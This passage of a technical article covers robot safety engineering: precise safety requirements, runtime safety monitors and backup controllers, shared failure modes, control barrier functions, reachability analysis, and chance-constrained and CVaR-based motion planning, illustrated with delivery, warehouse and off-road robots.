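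The invented robot's rule that it may enter a crossing only if no vehicle is "too close" has the same fault. Kivikangas and colleagues offer a way to fix it. They assume a driver takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes moderately, at 0.3 g. Stopping then requires 28.5 m of clear road at 30 km/h and 60.5 m at 50 km/h. But the robot needs 6.7 seconds to cross a 10 m road, and a bus at 50 km/h covers 93 m in that time. A bus driver 60.5 m away could stop but would have to brake, so the team would need to check whether standing passengers can stay on their feet.

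Unstated assumptions are harder to spot because the requirement looks complete without them. In simulations by Kivikangas and colleagues, the baggage tractor stopped in time for a pedestrian who came out from behind a parked car 10 m ahead. With a fully loaded trailer, it hit a pedestrian who appeared at the same distance. The same tractor could therefore meet or fail a requirement that gives the distance but not the load, depending on what it was towing.

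A requirement can also be vague about what the robot must do. *Towards Safe Robotic Agricultural Applications* (2023) describes a robot mower that must stop "and/or" request human help if its detection software gives no feedback within a time limit. A mower that called for help and kept cutting would comply. In simulation, combining two of the safety functions reduced collisions from 55 to 19 but lengthened the average run from 160 to 222 seconds. The "and/or" makes it impossible to tell whether any of the remaining 19 collisions broke the requirement.

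"The robot shall detect all persons" has most of these faults. It gives no distance, time limit or conditions, and no number of tests can prove "all". A robot that reported a person everywhere would satisfy it but never move. A better version is: "While the robot is driving in its operating domain, it shall report, within 0.3 s, any person who is within 6 m and at least half visible. It shall do so in at least 9,999 of 10,000 approaches, with no more than one false report per 10 km." These rates are examples, and the maker would have to derive real ones from the safety goal. People who are less than half visible need a separate requirement, such as a slow zone. Showing that a robot meets the detection rate with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss.

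## Safety monitors that override the planner

A robot's planner may have to obey a rule as simple as "The robot shall not enter the crossing on red", yet contain a neural network that no engineer can check line by line. A common solution is to add a safety monitor, a separate and much simpler component between the planner and the motors. The monitor compares each action the planner proposes with a short list of rules, and can stop or change the action before the robot moves. Engineers can then spend most of their checking effort on the monitor. In a hypothetical delivery robot, the monitor might read only the crossing signal, the robot's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and be able only to refuse entry to a crossing and apply the brakes.

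### Early monitors at Lancaster and Bristol

The design of the robot excavator LUCIE included a safety monitor by the mid-1990s. *LUCIE the Robot Excavator* (Seward, Margrave and colleagues, 1996) describes a "safety manager" with its own processor, separate from those for digging and for moving the arm. Digging took about seventy rules, and users might later retrain the machine for new tasks, so nobody could predict everything it would do. The safety manager therefore ignored how the digging software arrived at a command. It was meant to monitor the surroundings and permit or block any movement that might be dangerous, whether the movement came from a good rule, a bad rule or a software bug.

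The safety manager still depended on its sensors. LUCIE's laser scanner scanned only a thin horizontal plane, so it could miss anything entirely above or below it. It also detected only the closest obstacle in each direction, so the excavator's own arm could hide a person standing behind it. Seward and colleagues reduced the second problem by mounting the scanner on top of the cab.

The safety manager also had to act early enough to prevent a collision. Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993), in *Safety Critical Systems for Robot Excavation*, had defined a zone around the moving excavator in which even an emergency stop could not prevent a collision, so a monitor has to react before a person enters it. In a companion article of April 1996, Seward and Garman described the safety manager as still under development, so LUCIE is evidence that the design was sensible, but not that it prevented accidents.

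Woodman and colleagues tested a safety monitor for a part-sorting robot in simulation. The monitor consisted of 22 if-then rules, which they called safety policies. One rule slowed the robot if it detected a person while carrying an object. The monitor treated forward and backward movement separately, so it could stop the robot from approaching a hazard and still let it back away. If two rules called for different degrees of restriction, the stricter one applied.

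The researchers tested the monitor by injecting a command to drive forward while the robot was standing at a table. The monitor blocked the command, which they acknowledge was expected because the rule always applies when the robot detects a table ahead. The test shows that the blocking mechanism works, but it can't measure how often the robot would fail to detect a real table.

The monitor took 218 milliseconds on average to restrict the motors after a person appeared. The simulated robot moved at 0.15 m/s, so it travelled 33 mm in that time. The hypothetical delivery robot would travel 33 cm at its top speed, and the delay would use up almost half of its 0.5 s reaction time. A designer would also need to know the longest delay, because an average over 20 trials is a poor guide to the worst case.

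### A backup controller

Blocking a command may be enough for a robot that is standing still, but a moving robot needs another command in its place. The Simplex architecture provides one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a capable but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller when it detects danger. Engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to do the same job as the main controller. A delivery robot's backup, for example, has to bring the robot to a safe stop but doesn't have to complete the delivery.

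The monitor must switch to the backup early enough to prevent the harm. The invented robot needs 1.875 m to stop from top speed, so if its backup simply brakes, the monitor must take over before a stationary obstacle is closer than that. Control engineers use the term "region of attraction" for the set of states from which the backup is sure to recover.

Calculating this region is the hard part. Nesti and colleagues derived it mathematically for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. For a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they instead set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. They recommend this approach where it is difficult to write equations that cover every unsafe situation.

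A designer who is unsure how large the safe region is will make it too small, so the backup will take over unnecessarily. On wet paving, where its brakes are half as effective, the example robot needs 3 m to stop. If the monitor used 3 m in all weather, it would brake on dry days for obstacles that the planner still had room to steer around. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce these unnecessary takeovers by doing the heavy calculation for many conditions in advance, then assembling a region that fits current conditions while the robot drives. The decision to switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands. They tested the method on a real wheeled robot and suggest using it for parcel delivery, but the test task was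 to stay close to a path, which is easier than avoiding pedestrians.

Handing control back is risky too. If the monitor returns control as soon as the obstacle is 1.9 m away, the planner may drive forward again at once, and the robot will lurch as control switches back and forth. A common remedy is to require a larger distance, such as 2.5 m, before returning control. Another is to blend the two controllers' commands gradually, but Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel out. For example, if the planner steers left round a person and the backup steers right, averaging the commands can send the robot straight ahead, towards the person.

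### Choosing the rules

Even a monitor with only a few rules can have the wrong ones. SMOF, a method from the French laboratory LAAS, uses software to help derive the rules from a hazard analysis. *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)* (Masson, Machin and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with a mobile base that carries a robot arm. The arm must be folded whenever the base is moving faster than a set speed.

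The first step is to write this as a condition that must always hold. If the set speed is 0.5 m/s, the forbidden state is an extended arm at 0.5 m/s or more.

The second step is to add a warning region, so that the monitor acts before the robot reaches the forbidden state. If the base can accelerate at 1 m/s² and the monitor and brakes together take 0.1 s to act, the base can gain 0.1 m/s before it starts to slow. To keep the base within a 0.5 m/s limit, the warning region must therefore begin at 0.4 m/s.

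The third step is to choose an intervention for each warning state. The monitor here can brake the base or lock the arm in its folded position:

| Speed of the base | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 m/s | Safe | Safe |
| 0.4 to 0.5 m/s | Warning: lock the arm | Warning: brake |
| 0.5 m/s or more | Warning: lock the arm | Forbidden |

Braking alone can keep the robot safe, but the monitor would then have to keep the base below 0.5 m/s all the time, because if the base were moving fast with the arm folded, the arm could extend before the brakes had slowed it. Masson and colleagues call such rules safe but not "permissive", because they prevent the robot from reaching harmless states that it may need for its work. If the monitor can also lock the arm, the base can drive fast as long as the arm stays folded.

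In the last step, SMOF checks the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a model of the robot can reach. It confirms that the forbidden state is unreachable and that all the others remain reachable. With two interventions, each warning state has four options (neither, either one or both), so three warning states give 4³ = 64 possible sets of rules, which a computer can search easily.

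The check is reliable only if the model is accurate. The table treats the arm as either folded or extended, but a real arm may already be swinging outwards when the base reaches 0.4 m/s. If the arm takes 0.3 s to stop, the base could be moving at 0.7 m/s by then with the arm sticking out, so the arm needs a warning region too. A software update that doubled the base's acceleration would also make the 0.1 m/s margin too small, even though the monitor itself had not changed.

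Rules for different hazards can conflict even when each is reasonable alone. One rule might make the robot brake for a shelf ahead while another makes it speed up to get away from a forklift behind. SMOF therefore checks all the rules together, but the designers have to specify which interventions are incompatible.

LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists three industrial robots on which researchers have used SMOF: a manufacturing robot, a livestock feeder and an airport maintenance robot. The airport robot measures the brightness of runway lamps by passing a sensor 15 to 20 cm above them. A monitor that could only stop the robot near obstacles would have stopped it at every lamp, so the designers added an intervention that blocks turns towards the lamps. A more realistic model of the obstacles had 94 warning states, and with two interventions that gives 4^94, or more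 than 10^56, possible sets of rules. The software failed to find a suitable set, so the team wrote one by hand and confirmed it with the model checker, a much easier task than finding a set.

Other researchers have proved properties of the monitor itself. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for a robot that assembles products alongside people. The monitor slows the robot in a warning state, triggers a protective stop in a dangerous state and triggers an emergency stop in an emergency. Machine-checked proofs show that, in representative cases, each response is the least restrictive one permitted. The proofs rule out a class of programming errors, but if a sensor misses a hand near the gripper, the monitor will respond as if the hand were not there.

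### Amazon's proposed supervisor

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) examines warehouse robots that carry goods among workers at up to 2 m/s. Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, used STPA to analyse an assumed basic design that can only carry on as normal or make an emergency stop, and found nine unsafe control actions. A stop can come too late, for example, when 15 people and 8 robots are close together. Every component works within its specification, but the delays add up to 116 milliseconds, more than the 100 milliseconds Negri allows for 95% of stops.

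The proposed Runtime Safety Supervisor has three parts. A monitor checks for failing sensors, growing delays and inputs unlike the training data. A predictor estimates how the situation will develop, and a decision engine can change the robot's operating mode, slow it down or stop it. The intended speed limits are 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m. The supervisor resends any safety command that isn't acknowledged within 10 milliseconds. This is useful because in one of the analysed failures, radio interference wipes out an emergency stop command.

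Some of the eight requirements are less strict than they look. After detecting an unfamiliar input, the system has 2 seconds to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s, and a robot that waited nearly that long to brake would travel almost 4 m. Another requires detecting at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, which would permit 1,000 misses. Negri expects the robot's existing perception software to achieve this figure, so the supervisor isn't meant to improve the detection rate.

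The presentation states that the design satisfies all eight requirements, but Negri labels the work as in development, and as of March 2026 neither the 30-day pilot with 10 robots nor the six-month trial with 120 had been scheduled. The setting is also an indoor warehouse with a structured layout, so even good results would be weak evidence of how the design would perform on a pavement.

### When the planner and monitor fail together

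Suppose the invented robot's planner makes a wrong decision to enter once in 1,000 crossings, and the monitor misses 1% of those errors. If the two fail independently, the rate of wrong entries is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This just meets the limit set by the safety goal. Building a planner that is right 99.9% of the time and a monitor that catches 99% of its errors is far easier than building a planner that errs only once in 100,000 crossings.

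Now suppose that the planner and the monitor use the same camera, and that a tenth of the planner's errors come from misleading images. The monitor reads the same images and misses all of those errors. It still misses 1% of the rest, so the rate is:

1/1,000 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 10.9/100,000

The robot now enters wrongly about 11 times as often as the limit allows. Improving the monitor hardly helps:

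| Planner errors that come from the shared camera | Wrong entries per 100,000 crossings if the monitor misses 1% of other errors | If it misses 0.1% of other errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

If the planner and monitor share a tenth of their errors, making the monitor ten times better reduces wrong entries by only about 7%. The money would be better spent on a second source of information, such as a radio link to the traffic signals. If Starship's account of the Tallinn crash is right, a monitor that used the same camera and software to read the signal would probably have approved the entry.

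Duplicate computing systems are still vulnerable to design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Woodman and colleagues give the example of a shared speed sensor that reads too low. The controller speeds up to compensate, and the safety layer doesn't detect the problem because it uses the same reading.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) notes that a planner and monitor may share power, processors, communication, timing and memory as well as sensors, and warns that drawing them as separate boxes does not prove they are independent. Nesti and colleagues run a neural network controller and its backup on one chip, with software that keeps them strictly apart. This protects the backup if the neural network's side crashes or a hacker takes it over, but a chip failure could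 disable both.

A planner and a monitor that use different sensors may still fail in the same situations. Suppose half of the planner's errors happen in heavy rain, when the monitor misses 10% of them instead of 1%. The rate of undetected errors is then 5.5 in 100,000, even though the planner and monitor share no parts. A maker who claims that the two fail independently should therefore test the monitor on the planner's real errors, in the conditions where they happened. Testing it on artificial errors at random times would make it look better than it is.

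### False interventions

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) distinguishes two ways a car's airbag can fail. It may stay folded in a crash, or inflate when there is no crash, shocking and distracting the driver. A safety monitor can likewise fail to intervene when needed or intervene unnecessarily, and reducing one kind of failure usually increases the other.

Suppose the invented robot's monitor wrongly refuses 1% of safe entries. A fleet of 1,000 robots making 27,000 crossings a day would then have about 270 false refusals a day. The planner makes only 27 errors a day, so about ten out of eleven interventions are false. Remote staff who review them may well get used to pressing "continue", and would then be likely to approve some of the planner's errors too.

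The maker could loosen the monitor. If this cut false refusals to 27 a day but made the monitor miss 3% of the planner's errors, wrong entries would triple to 3 in 100,000, even without a shared camera. Whether 243 fewer delays a day justify that risk depends on the consequences of a delay. A false refusal at the kerb holds the robot up for a minute or so, but a false stop halfway across the road could cause an accident, so the monitor should make its strictest checks before the robot leaves the pavement.

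Negri lists a needless stop as one of the nine unsafe actions, though only because it interrupts the work. The requirements also allow fewer than 2% of interventions to create a new hazard. That limit could still permit many hazards on a road. If it applied to the invented fleet's 297 daily interventions, almost six a day could be hazardous. Graduated responses help, because if a doubtful obstacle turns out to be a shadow, slowing down for it does less harm than an emergency stop.

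### Hazards that nobody foresaw

The most serious objection to monitors is that people write the monitors' rules from a list of known hazards, so there are no rules for hazards missing from the list. Woodman and colleagues concede that their checklist can't cover every hazard.

A safety monitor can block a dangerous action without foreseeing its cause. The rule "Never be on the road when vehicles have right of way" applies whether the cause is a misread signal, a software bug or a hacker. It would also protect bus passengers, even if its author never thought of them. This is a strong argument for writing rules about the robot's position and speed instead of about particular accidents. However, such rules work only for the harms they cover, and only if the monitor can tell that they are being broken.

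A monitor can also respond to unexpected conditions without identifying a specific hazard. Two of the Bristol policies stop the robot if its weight changes unexpectedly or if it moves when it shouldn't, whatever the reason. Amazon's supervisor would slow the robot when its inputs don't resemble its training data. Such rules can catch some hazards that nobody listed, but unfamiliar things are often harmless, and the rules can miss a danger in a familiar-looking scene. In Tallinn, for example, the robot may have detected what looked like an ordinary green light.

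The strictest monitor blocks anything it doesn't recognise as safe. This could suit an excavator, which can usually wait while someone checks the trench. On a pavement, such a monitor would keep intervening unnecessarily, and stopping isn't always safe. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a separate safety system with a formally verified part that intervenes. It similarly notes that which states are safe depends on the robot's surroundings, so the robot's makers still need a full safety argument that defines them.

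## Safety constraints inside planning and control

A safety monitor that blocks a bad plan leaves the robot briefly without one, so engineers also put safety requirements into the calculation that chooses the plan. A common type of planner simulates many possible movements over the next few seconds, gives each one a penalty score and picks the one with the lowest. The robot carries out only the start of that movement before the planner repeats the calculation with new sensor data. Control engineers call this model predictive control. Baxter, Epureanu and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy*, describe a planner for a full-size off-road vehicle that can compare about 200,000 four-second steering sequences for each decision.

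### Penalties and hard constraints

The simplest way to include a requirement is to add a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the invented delivery robot's planner picks the route with the fewest points, counting 1 point per second of travel and 20 points for passing within 0.5 m of a person. The robot goes round the person if that takes 15 seconds longer, but passes close if going round takes 30 seconds longer. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) uses a similar score for driving through a field of boulders. It adds up the distance to the goal, a penalty for speeding, and the risk of the ground multiplied by the vehicle's speed, each with its own weight.

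A hard constraint is the natural way to encode a "shall not" requirement. For example, it can rule out every plan that brings the robot within 0.5 m of a person, however long the detour. But if someone walks up and stands 0.4 m away, every plan breaks the constraint, including standing still, so the planner cannot return a plan. A penalty for getting too close would still rank backing away above driving on.

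Baxter and colleagues use a collision penalty so large that it works almost like a hard constraint. The planner adds a million points for each second at the edge of an obstacle and 5 for each second of travel, so it would accept a delay of more than two days to avoid one second at the edge. The penalty begins 0.25 m outside the obstacle and grows as the vehicle goes further in, so if a collision is unavoidable, the planner picks a mild one. Rolling over carries the same penalty as hitting an obstacle, which may be reasonable among trees but would not be if the obstacle were a person.

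A controller can also treat safety as a hard constraint and relax the robot's task when the two conflict. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) apply this approach to cruise control. The controller is penalized for departing from the speed the user has set, but it must always keep the minimum following distance. They demonstrated the method on small wheeled robots that followed one another in a lane.

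### Control barrier functions

A controller must act now to keep a robot from breaking a limit, such as a minimum following distance, in two seconds' time. A control barrier function turns the limit into a constraint on the robot's current action. The function, usually written h, is zero or positive in every safe state. These states form the safe set, and the controller must keep the robot inside it.

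Suppose the invented robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a fixed obstacle, such as a bollard, at distance d. The obvious choice is h = d − 0.5, but it is too optimistic. At 0.6 m and 1.5 m/s, this h is still positive although the robot can no longer stop in time. Ames and colleagues give a recipe for a better formula: choose an evasive manoeuvre and let h be the smallest clearance the robot would have during it. If the manoeuvre is full braking at a = 1.0 m/s², the robot travels another v²/(2a) before it stops, so:

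h = d − 0.5 − v²/(2a)

At the robot's top speed of 1.5 m/s, h is zero when the robot is 1.625 m from the bollard. If it is any closer at that speed, even full braking will leave it less than 0.5 m away.

The second ingredient is a limit on how fast h may fall. With a rate constant γ, the condition is:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh

If γ is 1 per second and h is 1 m, h may fall by at most 1 m per second. At 0.1 m, it may fall by only 0.1 m per second, and at zero it may not fall at all. The robot can therefore approach the edge of the safe set but not cross it. Some earlier versions did not allow h to fall anywhere, which would have stopped a robot from approaching anything. Ames and colleagues allow any function of h that is zero at zero and always increasing. A constant multiple of h is the simplest choice, and *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses it.

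To turn the condition into a command, let u be the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The distance shrinks at v metres per second, and h changes at a rate of −v − vu/a. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

For a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s with γ = 1 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the bollard | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
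|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2.375 m | 0.58 m/s² |
| 3 m | 1.375 m | −0.08 m/s² |
| 2 m | 0.375 m | −0.75 m/s² |
| 1.625 m | 0 m | −1.0 m/s² (full braking) |

The last step is the safety filter, which makes the smallest change to the planner's command that satisfies the condition. It chooses the permitted u that minimises (u − u_planned)². For a robot that can only speed up or brake, this is the lower of the planned acceleration and the limit. If the planner proposes a steady speed at 3 m, the filter changes the acceleration from 0 to −0.08 m/s². If the planner is already braking at 0.3 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged at 3 m but increases the braking to 0.75 m/s² at 2 m. Like a safety monitor, the filter works regardless of what produced the command.

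The table describes a robot that reaches each distance at full speed, as it might if the bollard came into view late. If the filter has been active all along, the robot starts braking at 3.125 m, passes the 2 m mark at about 1.3 m/s, and never brakes harder than about 0.64 m/s². It approaches the 0.5 m line more and more slowly.

The rate constant γ determines how early the filter intervenes, and *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats it as an adjustable setting that ranges from permissive to cautious. With γ = 5 per second, the hypothetical robot would start braking only at 1.925 m and would then need almost its full braking power, leaving little in reserve for a wet patch. With γ = 0.5 per second, it would start braking at 4.625 m and hold up anyone behind it.

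### Adding the reaction delay

These figures assume that the brakes act at once, but at top speed the invented robot travels 0.75 m during its 0.5 s reaction time. The filter should therefore apply the rule to the robot's predicted position when the command takes effect. At a measured distance of 3 m, it must use the limit for 2.25 m, which is −0.58 m/s² instead of −0.08 m/s². It must command full braking at a measured distance of 2.375 m. If the robot is already slowing down, the prediction must also include commands already sent that have not yet taken effect.

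Subtracting 0.5v from the invented robot's h does not fully account for its half-second delay in braking. The subtraction would follow Ames and colleagues' rule for following another vehicle, h = D − τv, where D is the distance to that vehicle and τ is a minimum time gap. The robot's safe set would then begin at the correct distance, 2.375 m, but the limit on acceleration there, derived as before, would be only −0.75 m/s². This limit is too weak because the formula assumes that the robot starts slowing down immediately, which would shorten its reaction distance. The robot can't slow down for another half second, and by then it is at 1.625 m, where it needs full braking.

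### Where the filter fails

The guarantee holds only if a permitted command always exists. None exists if a bollard first comes into view at 1.2 m, because the formula then requires braking at 1.28 m/s² and the brakes can deliver only 1.0. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that filters commonly have this problem when safety conflicts with the motors' limits. They give tests that show in advance where a solution exists, but mainly for machines with linear equations and linear safety formulas. The invented robot's formula contains v², so its makers would need a different check. They would also have to specify what the robot does when the filter finds no solution, which here should be full braking.

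A filter can also keep a robot safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters create standstills and endless loops that the original controller did not have. Suppose the robot's goal is directly behind a lamp post. The planner keeps commanding the robot forwards and the filter keeps cancelling the command, so the robot stands in front of the post although there is room on both sides. The filter makes only the smallest change that keeps the current command safe, and going round the post would require a different plan.

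A filter also does nothing about a bollard that the robot hasn't detected.

### Reachability analysis

Finding a good h is hard when the robot can steer as well as brake and the people around it are moving. Reachability analysis replaces the engineer's formula with a computation that works backwards from failure. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) defines the result of this computation as the set of states from which even the best possible control cannot prevent failure within a given time under worst-case disturbances, and all states outside this set are safe.

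For the robot and the bollard, with no disturbances and no steering, this method gives the same boundary as the formula because no action works better than full braking. The method helps when the best escape is less obvious, such as braking a little and then swerving. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), it yields the largest safe set that any filter could enforce under the same assumptions. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes it as less short-sighted than a barrier function because it looks ahead over a period of time.

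Computing time limits reachability analysis. If the computer divides each variable into 100 values, distance and speed give 10,000 combinations. Describing the robot by position, heading and speed, and one pedestrian by position and velocity, takes eight variables and gives 10^16 combinations. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five variables, although neural networks can approximate the answer for more.

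Engineers therefore usually do the computation before the robot sets out. One method, FaSTrack, computes in advance the furthest the real robot could stray from a plan made with a simple model, then enlarges every obstacle by that distance. The result still depends on the disturbances the engineers assume. If they assume that a pedestrian may run at 2.8 m/s in any direction at any moment, most of a busy pavement will count as unsafe.

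### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits the probability of breaking a requirement. It is a compromise between planning for the worst case, which is often too strict, and ignoring uncertainty, which is too lax. Suppose a robot's estimate of its distance from a person standing on the pavement has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the errors are normally distributed. To keep the risk of contact at 1%, the planner adds a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.70 m. For a risk of 1 in 100,000, it needs 4.26 standard deviations, or 1.28 m, so making the risk a thousand times smaller adds only 58 cm to the margin.

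This trade-off depends on the tail of the error distribution, which nobody has measured well. Suppose that one reading in 1,000 comes from a reflection, and that the errors in those readings have a standard deviation of 3 m instead of 0.3 m. The overall standard deviation rises only from 0.30 m to 0.31 m, so an engineer who checks the spread of the errors will hardly notice. The 0.70 m margin still gives a risk close to 1%, but the risk with the 1.28 m margin rises to about 1 in 2,900, nearly 35 times the intended level.

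A planner can avoid assuming that errors follow a bell curve. *Moment State Dynamical Systems for Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Motion Planning* (2020) uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.3 m, a 1% risk requires a margin of almost 3 m, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 requires 95 m, which is too large for any delivery robot. An engineer who wants a very small risk and a usable margin needs evidence about rare errors, such as a long record of sensor readings checked against true distances.

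Designers also have to specify what the probability in a chance constraint refers to. If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 passes 200 people a day, a 1% risk of contact with each person passed means 2,000 contacts a day on average, and a risk of 1 in 100,000 still means two.

Planners usually apply the risk limit to each step of a plan, and the risks can add up. At ten steps a second, a five-second plan has 50 steps. If each step carries a 1% risk and the errors are independent, the risk for the whole plan is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. If the same error persists throughout, for example because a sensor is slightly misaligned, the risk for a robot driving alongside a wall stays near 1%. The real figure is usually between these two.

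The cautious method assumes the worst case and adds the risks of all the steps together. To keep the total below 1%, each of the 50 steps can carry a risk of only 0.02%, which requires a margin of 1.06 m. *CC-VPSTO* (2024) describes the same division with several obstacles. With five people nearby, the planner has to split the 1% into 250 parts, and the margin grows to 1.18 m. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling [with Appendices]* (2020) argues that adding the risks makes planners far too cautious, and that the estimated risk depends on the length of the step. Checking twenty times a second instead of ten would roughly double the sum, even though the robot would move in the same way.

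Underestimating the probability of a collision is worse than overestimating it. *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) warns that some approximations underestimate it, so a planner that uses them may accept unsafe plans. When a manufacturer reports a collision probability, a reviewer should ask whether it is an upper bound or an estimate.

The planner can also divide the allowed risk unevenly between steps. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) builds on an idea by Ono and Williams, who moved risk from the steps that don't need it to those that do. Suppose only five of the 50 steps pass close to someone. The planner could allow each of them 0.19% and let the other 45 share the remaining 0.05%. The total is still 1%, but the margin at those five steps falls from 1.06 m to 0.87 m, which could be enough to let the robot through on a narrow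 pavement.

### Conditional value at risk

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation but not its severity. A robot that slightly exceeds its limit in 1% of cases and one that falls down a shaft in 1% of cases would both satisfy the same constraint. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for severity by averaging the losses in the worst outcomes. The parameter α sets what fraction of outcomes count as the worst. At α = 0.9, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 10%.

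Suppose a robot can cross a pile of rubble by two routes. The long route always carries a penalty of 3 points. The short route carries a penalty of 1 point in 95% of cases and 30 points in the other 5%, when the rubble gives way. The short route's average penalty is 2.45, so a planner that minimises the average will choose it. A planner that minimises the average over the worst tenth of outcomes (α = 0.9) will choose the long route, because the short route's worst tenth is half 30s and half 1s, which average 15.5, compared with 3 for the long route.

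Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *STEP*, describe how they used CVaR in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition of the US defence research agency in which robots explored tunnels, caves and a mock-up of urban underground spaces. Their planner worked in four stages:

1. It combined laser scans into a grid map of the ground's height, with an uncertainty for each cell.
2. It estimated several dangers in each cell, including collisions, high steps, tipping over, slipping and sudden drops. It recognised a possible drop by a gap in the laser returns, but only after the robot had viewed the place from enough different positions.
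3. It combined the dangers into one cost with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and calculated the CVaR.
4. It searched the map for a long route with low CVaR, then planned the next few seconds of motion along it. Cells above a maximum risk counted as obstacles.

If costs are normally distributed, CVaR is the mean μ plus a multiple of the standard deviation σ, 0.19 at α = 0.1 and 1.75 at α = 0.9. A distant cell with μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2 would score 0.34 at the lower, optimistic setting and 0.65 at the higher, cautious one. Some of the team's maps classed anything above 0.5 as risky, so the cautious robot would avoid the cell. If a better view then reduced σ to 0.05, the cautious score would drop to 0.39 and the robot could enter. In simulation, low values of α produced short routes and high values produced long detours.

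Dixit and colleagues tested the planner on wheeled and four-legged robots at the competition and in a lava tube, a mine and an abandoned subway. They report that the robots found safe paths through the difficult parts of the competition course. They don't compare these robots there with ones that planned without CVaR, so the field tests show that the method works underground but not how much CVaR contributed.

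Two design choices would need care on a pavement. The constraints on risk and tilt contain slack, so the planner can break them and incur a penalty. And if the planner finds no feasible path, it can lower α until one appears. This makes sense in an empty cave, where the robot may otherwise be lost, but near people it would loosen the safety requirement when the situation is most dangerous. The method also assumes a bell curve, so it can misjudge rare disasters just as a chance constraint can, and it doesn't predict moving obstacles.

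### Off-road results from 2025 and 2026

CVaR is now common enough that *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) uses a planner inspired by STEP as one of its baselines. In the clearest field comparison, *TravSUITE* (2026), Triest, Shaban and colleagues sent a full-size all-terrain vehicle around a snowy 1.4 km course with trees, bushes and man-made obstacles. The safety operator intervened twice without CVaR, both times because of a collision, and once with it, when there were no collisions. The average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 m/s with CVaR, which adds about 20 seconds to the course.

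The planner without CVaR drove at some traffic cones, which had not appeared in the training data. Their estimated cost was too low on average but very uncertain, and because CVaR accounts for that uncertainty, the planner using it went around them through the grass. This is encouraging because robots often meet unfamiliar objects outdoors. However, two collisions against none could easily be luck. The operator could intervene only if a collision was imminent or the vehicle had stopped making progress, so the remaining intervention with CVaR must have been for lack of progress.

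*ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in planners that average the possible heights of the ground before assessing its danger. Suppose the laser can't see beyond an edge, and the ground there is equally likely to be half a metre higher or lower. The average is level, so the planner calculates a slope of zero, although both possibilities involve a dangerous step. Zuo and colleagues instead generate many possible surfaces, calculate the danger of each, and then combine the results. In simulation, their robot reached its goal in more than 90% of runs, compared with less than 40% for an existing method. They also drove a real robot over rough ground.

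Predicting what the vehicle will do may work even better than rating the terrain, because a car can bounce through a rut that looks too steep or slide sideways into a ditch on a slope that looks harmless. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *EGT*, trained a model to predict how a vehicle and its steering controller would follow a proposed path. In 650 simulated trials, it wrongly rejected 2.2% of the safe paths, compared with 11.4% to 39.5% for older methods, and wrongly accepted 7.7% of the unsafe ones. These rates and the overall accuracy of 97.4% imply that only about 50 of the 650 paths were unsafe and that the model accepted about four of them. That is too few to reliably estimate how often it accepts unsafe paths, which is the error that matters most for safety. The outdoor tests consisted of three demonstrations.

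Planners often prevent rollovers by limiting sideways acceleration, but on loose soil this constraint can have no effect. The vehicle tested by Baxter and colleagues had a limit of 5.0 m/s², but the soil was so loose that the tyres would slide at about 3.9 m/s². The simple model inside the planner could therefore never predict a violation. The vehicle could still roll over if a wheel hit a bank of earth, a possibility the model left out.

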